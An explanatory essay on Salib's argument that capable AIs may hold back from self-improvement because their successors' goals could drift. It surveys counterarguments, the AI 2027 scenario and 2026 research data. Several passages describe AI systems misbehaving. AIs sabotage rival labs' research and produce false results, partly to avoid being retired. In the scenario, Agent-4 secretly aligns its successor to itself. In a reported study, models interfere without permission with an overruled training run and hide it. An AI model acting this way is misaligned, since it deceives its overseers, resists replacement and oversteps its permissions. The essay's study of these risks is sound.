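Two AIs that each count only their own paperclips are rivals, even if their goals look identical. Salib therefore considers two AIs that share a single objective function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour during training. Anything that raised one AI's score would then raise the other's. He thinks they could still become enemies, because an AI may not want what its objective function measures.

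AI researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. During training, an AI comes to pursue something that usually went along with a high score, instead of what the score was meant to reward. Salib compares it to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people came to want food and sex. Even people who know about natural selection care more about not starving than about having the most descendants.

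Suppose developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it learns to make them by bending metal. It may come to value the bending itself. Suppose it then trains a successor on the same objective function, and the successor finds that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor scores higher on the objective function, but it is also a powerful rival for metal to the first AI, which values bending. If the first AI retrained itself instead, it would not create a rival, but it could still come to value casting and no longer care about bending.

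Salib cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022), who trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest required one key, and the AI was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests. It still collected every key it could find before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

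Salib expects misgeneralisation in most capable AIs. Many different goals lead to the same behaviour in training, and training reinforces whichever one the AI pursues first. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. For example, a person can decide what to do in the morning more easily by thinking about food than by thinking about the number of their descendants. Developers also discard AIs that they catch pursuing the score itself, for example by tampering with it.

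The conflict may be less complete than this example suggests. Salib admits that an AI's learned goals would probably be less tidy than "bend metal". If the successor valued several things, including a little bending, it might still be worth building. Suppose the first AI could bend a million paperclips alone, while the successor would make 10²⁰ and bend only one in a billion of them. That is still 10¹¹ bent paperclips, 100,000 times as many. An AI that wanted as many bent paperclips as possible would build this successor, but would refuse to build one that cared only about casting.

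### Which ability comes first

Salib argues that whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on when it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved AI with its own goals. He considers every possible order.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, seeing the risk, alignment | Improves itself until it sees the risk, then pauses | Moderate |
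| Self-improvement, alignment, seeing the risk | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| Seeing the risk, self-improvement, alignment | Waits until it has solved alignment | Low |
| Seeing the risk, alignment, self-improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment before the other two, in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks AIs will most likely become able to see the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment. To see the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable AI might have different ones. Deliberate self-improvement requires the same understanding plus the skills of a leading machine learning researcher. Alignment is harder because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build a capable AI with the right goals. Anyone looking for a way to build one with the right goals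 will probably find a way to build a capable one first.

The same order holds among people. Most can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. When Salib wrote, GPT-4 could explain why one AI might threaten another but did not seem very good at machine learning research.

Salib also finds some comfort in the dangerous orderings. If alignment were easier than improving AI, humans should be close to solving it, because they can already improve AI. This is reassuring only if alignment is about equally hard for humans and AIs. An AI that could run thousands of experiments on itself might find alignment easy while humans still found it hard.

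Salib bases a forecast on the most likely order. Once AIs are about as capable as people, he expects a temporary plateau, "at least if AIs have their way", because they will be intelligent enough to see the danger but not to remove it. He thinks humans will then have a fair chance of solving alignment first, unless they waste it by pushing AI past human level themselves.

The forecast assumes that an AI will refuse to take the risk if it sees it. Human behavior doesn't support this assumption, since the companies building AI know the arguments that it is dangerous and continue anyway. Salib attributes this partly to an arms race, in which each company expects its rivals to continue if it stops.

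Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than humans. They could show each other their code, which would make a promise not to improve easier to check. An AI facing an exact copy of itself might infer what the copy will do. There would also be few AIs to coordinate at first. They might even stop humans from building better AIs by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or producing false results. They would also have a selfish reason to do this, because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

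This would be a strange kind of safety, because AIs able to sabotage every leading laboratory without losing control of the situation would already be very powerful, and nothing in the argument implies that they would be friendly. One reader of the draft doubted that such an arrangement could last and asked what would happen when it ended.

### Improvements that leave goals alone

Other readers thought Salib had too narrow an idea of self-improvement. One imagined his own mind running on a computer. He would happily install faster processors and more memory, and might attach a calculator or a search engine. He would be warier of changing how he thought, but the safe improvements might make him clever enough to check the riskier ones. Another reader expected an AI to learn more about the world, make copies of itself and train narrow AIs to act as its "fingers". He saw no reason for this to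 stop at human level.

Salib partly anticipates this. Better hardware could require many visible steps, perhaps including building a semiconductor factory, which would give humans a chance to notice. A mind that ran much faster might also develop new priorities. A simulated human brain running at very high speed would have trouble dealing with the slow physical world, and would probably solve problems differently from the original person. But an AI could rent faster computers without building a factory, and a modest increase in speed might not change what it wants.

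Salib compares an AI's copies to companies and governments, which often act in ways that few of their members want. A reader suggested that the AI could delete each copy after a short time or a single task, and forbid copies from making more copies. That leaves much less time for the copies' goals to drift. The reader conceded that some risk would remain, but expected an AI to accept it if it was under pressure from competitors or afraid of being shut down.

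In his replies, Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk but thought they were less likely to transform an AI's abilities. He added that the risky ones would be equally risky whether a human or an AI made them. But this does not protect humans from the safer ones. An improvement that makes a paperclip AI ten times faster without changing its goal is a success for the AI, and it is exactly what humans have to fear. AI will plateau at human level only if the safe improvements run out by then, and Salib gives little reason to think they will.

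Other people have reached the basic idea independently. One asked online why a future AI would risk modifying itself, since the arguments that alignment is hard apply no matter how intelligent the builder is. A typical answer was that an AI could inspect itself and experiment on copies of itself far more easily than humans can study an AI.

### The case for expecting self-improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, take the opposite view. "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will," they write in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give the traditional reason, that you can probably get more of whatever you want by becoming smarter. They expect an AI to correct whatever it regards as a flaw in itself, which might include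 any concern for humans that its developers had instilled.

Yudkowsky and Soares, however, are describing a later time, when AIs can edit the mass of numbers that determines their behaviour or design a more comprehensible AI. Today's AIs do not understand those numbers. An AI that did might already have solved much of its alignment problem, and Salib would also expect it to improve itself. The dispute is about the period before that. Human developers make better models without understanding how they work, so an AI could probably learn to do the same, and it would then face the risk that Salib describes.

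One of their own examples supports caution. They describe drug addiction as a series of changes that people make to themselves, sometimes by mistake, and then no longer want to undo. An AI that foresaw similar changes to its goals would have a reason not to make the first one.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, shows how an AI might see the danger and continue anyway. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses an AI called Agent-4 to design its replacement, Agent-5. Agent-4 likes succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and treats the company's other rules as a nuisance. The company wants Agent-5 to follow those rules, but Agent-4 secretly plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead. An older AI finds signs of sabotage, but the committee overseeing the project votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

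Agent-4 then has to solve "its own alignment problem". It knows little about how AI goals work, and its own are so jumbled that it can't tell which ones it wants to pass on. It avoids most of these questions by giving Agent-5 one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is running within about a month.

This is the order Salib thought most likely, with a very short pause. He expected humans and AIs to have similar chances of solving alignment, but in the scenario about ten human specialists and many weaker AIs compete with 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each a better AI researcher than any human and running at 60 times human speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not treat Agent-4's success as certain. In a note to the scenario, they give one reason an AI might try to escape instead, which is that aligning a successor could be difficult.

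Gans's proof also depends on the paperclip AI being able to leave its successor switched off and go on making paperclips. Agent-4 doesn't have that option, because OpenBrain will build Agent-5 whatever Agent-4 does, so Agent-4 can only try to influence which successor is built. Suppose the company's version would have a 1% chance of sharing Agent-4's goals, and secret interference would raise this to 20%. In the earlier example, an AI with logarithmic utility would leave a successor off unless the successor had about a 30% chance of being loyal. Even that AI would gain by interfering here, as long as the risk of being caught was small.

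### AI research in 2026

AIs now do much of the work of building better AIs. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every working day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

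Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

Progress has not levelled off. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured how long a task models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. On the largely software tasks used by the evaluation organisation METR, that length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The models were weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

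Another METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), suggested that AI might have doubled the pace of progress at the company. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The researcher Tom Davidson still concluded, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He noted that a shortage of computing power had not yet limited the speed-up, but thought it still could.

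None of this refutes Salib, because his forecast applies only if AIs get their way, and people still decide what to build. OpenAI wrote in September that its staff still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what its agents produced, and people had stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Salib also excludes narrow tools that people use to improve AI if the tools have no awareness of their own goals, although he considers such tools a serious danger.

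Models help to build their successors even though GPT-4 could already explain why an AI might not want to. Perhaps they have no lasting goal that a successor could threaten. A model whose only goal is to finish its current task loses nothing if that task produces a better model. Developers also have reason to keep models this way, and would probably retrain or replace one that refused to help. The condition in Salib's forecast could therefore remain unmet even when AIs do nearly all the research.

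Models do sometimes interfere with AI research when they object to it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory. Each played a research agent that had objected to a planned training run because it would stop a model from saying that it withdrew its consent. The team had overruled the objection. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each model, and another AI classified the results:

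- Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them.
- Kimi K2.6 hid its interference in one run and interfered openly in 10.
- The other ten models never hid any interference, but each interfered openly in between 2 and 13 runs.

These rates do not predict how often models would do this in real work. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario until they found them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test. The scenario also did not pose Gans's choice, because the models objected to the treatment of an AI and the training run would not have created a stronger rival. A direct test would need a model with a goal of its own, the means to build a more powerful AI, and the option of continuing without building it. But at least one current model will, in a simulation, tamper in the way Salib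 imagined, by spoiling an experiment and reporting success.

One model's resistance might not slow a laboratory much. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the computing power allocated to that class of model fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed, and other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost. People imposed that restriction, but a company could shift its work similarly if its best model refused to help. Salib's plateau would therefore probably require many models to refuse together.
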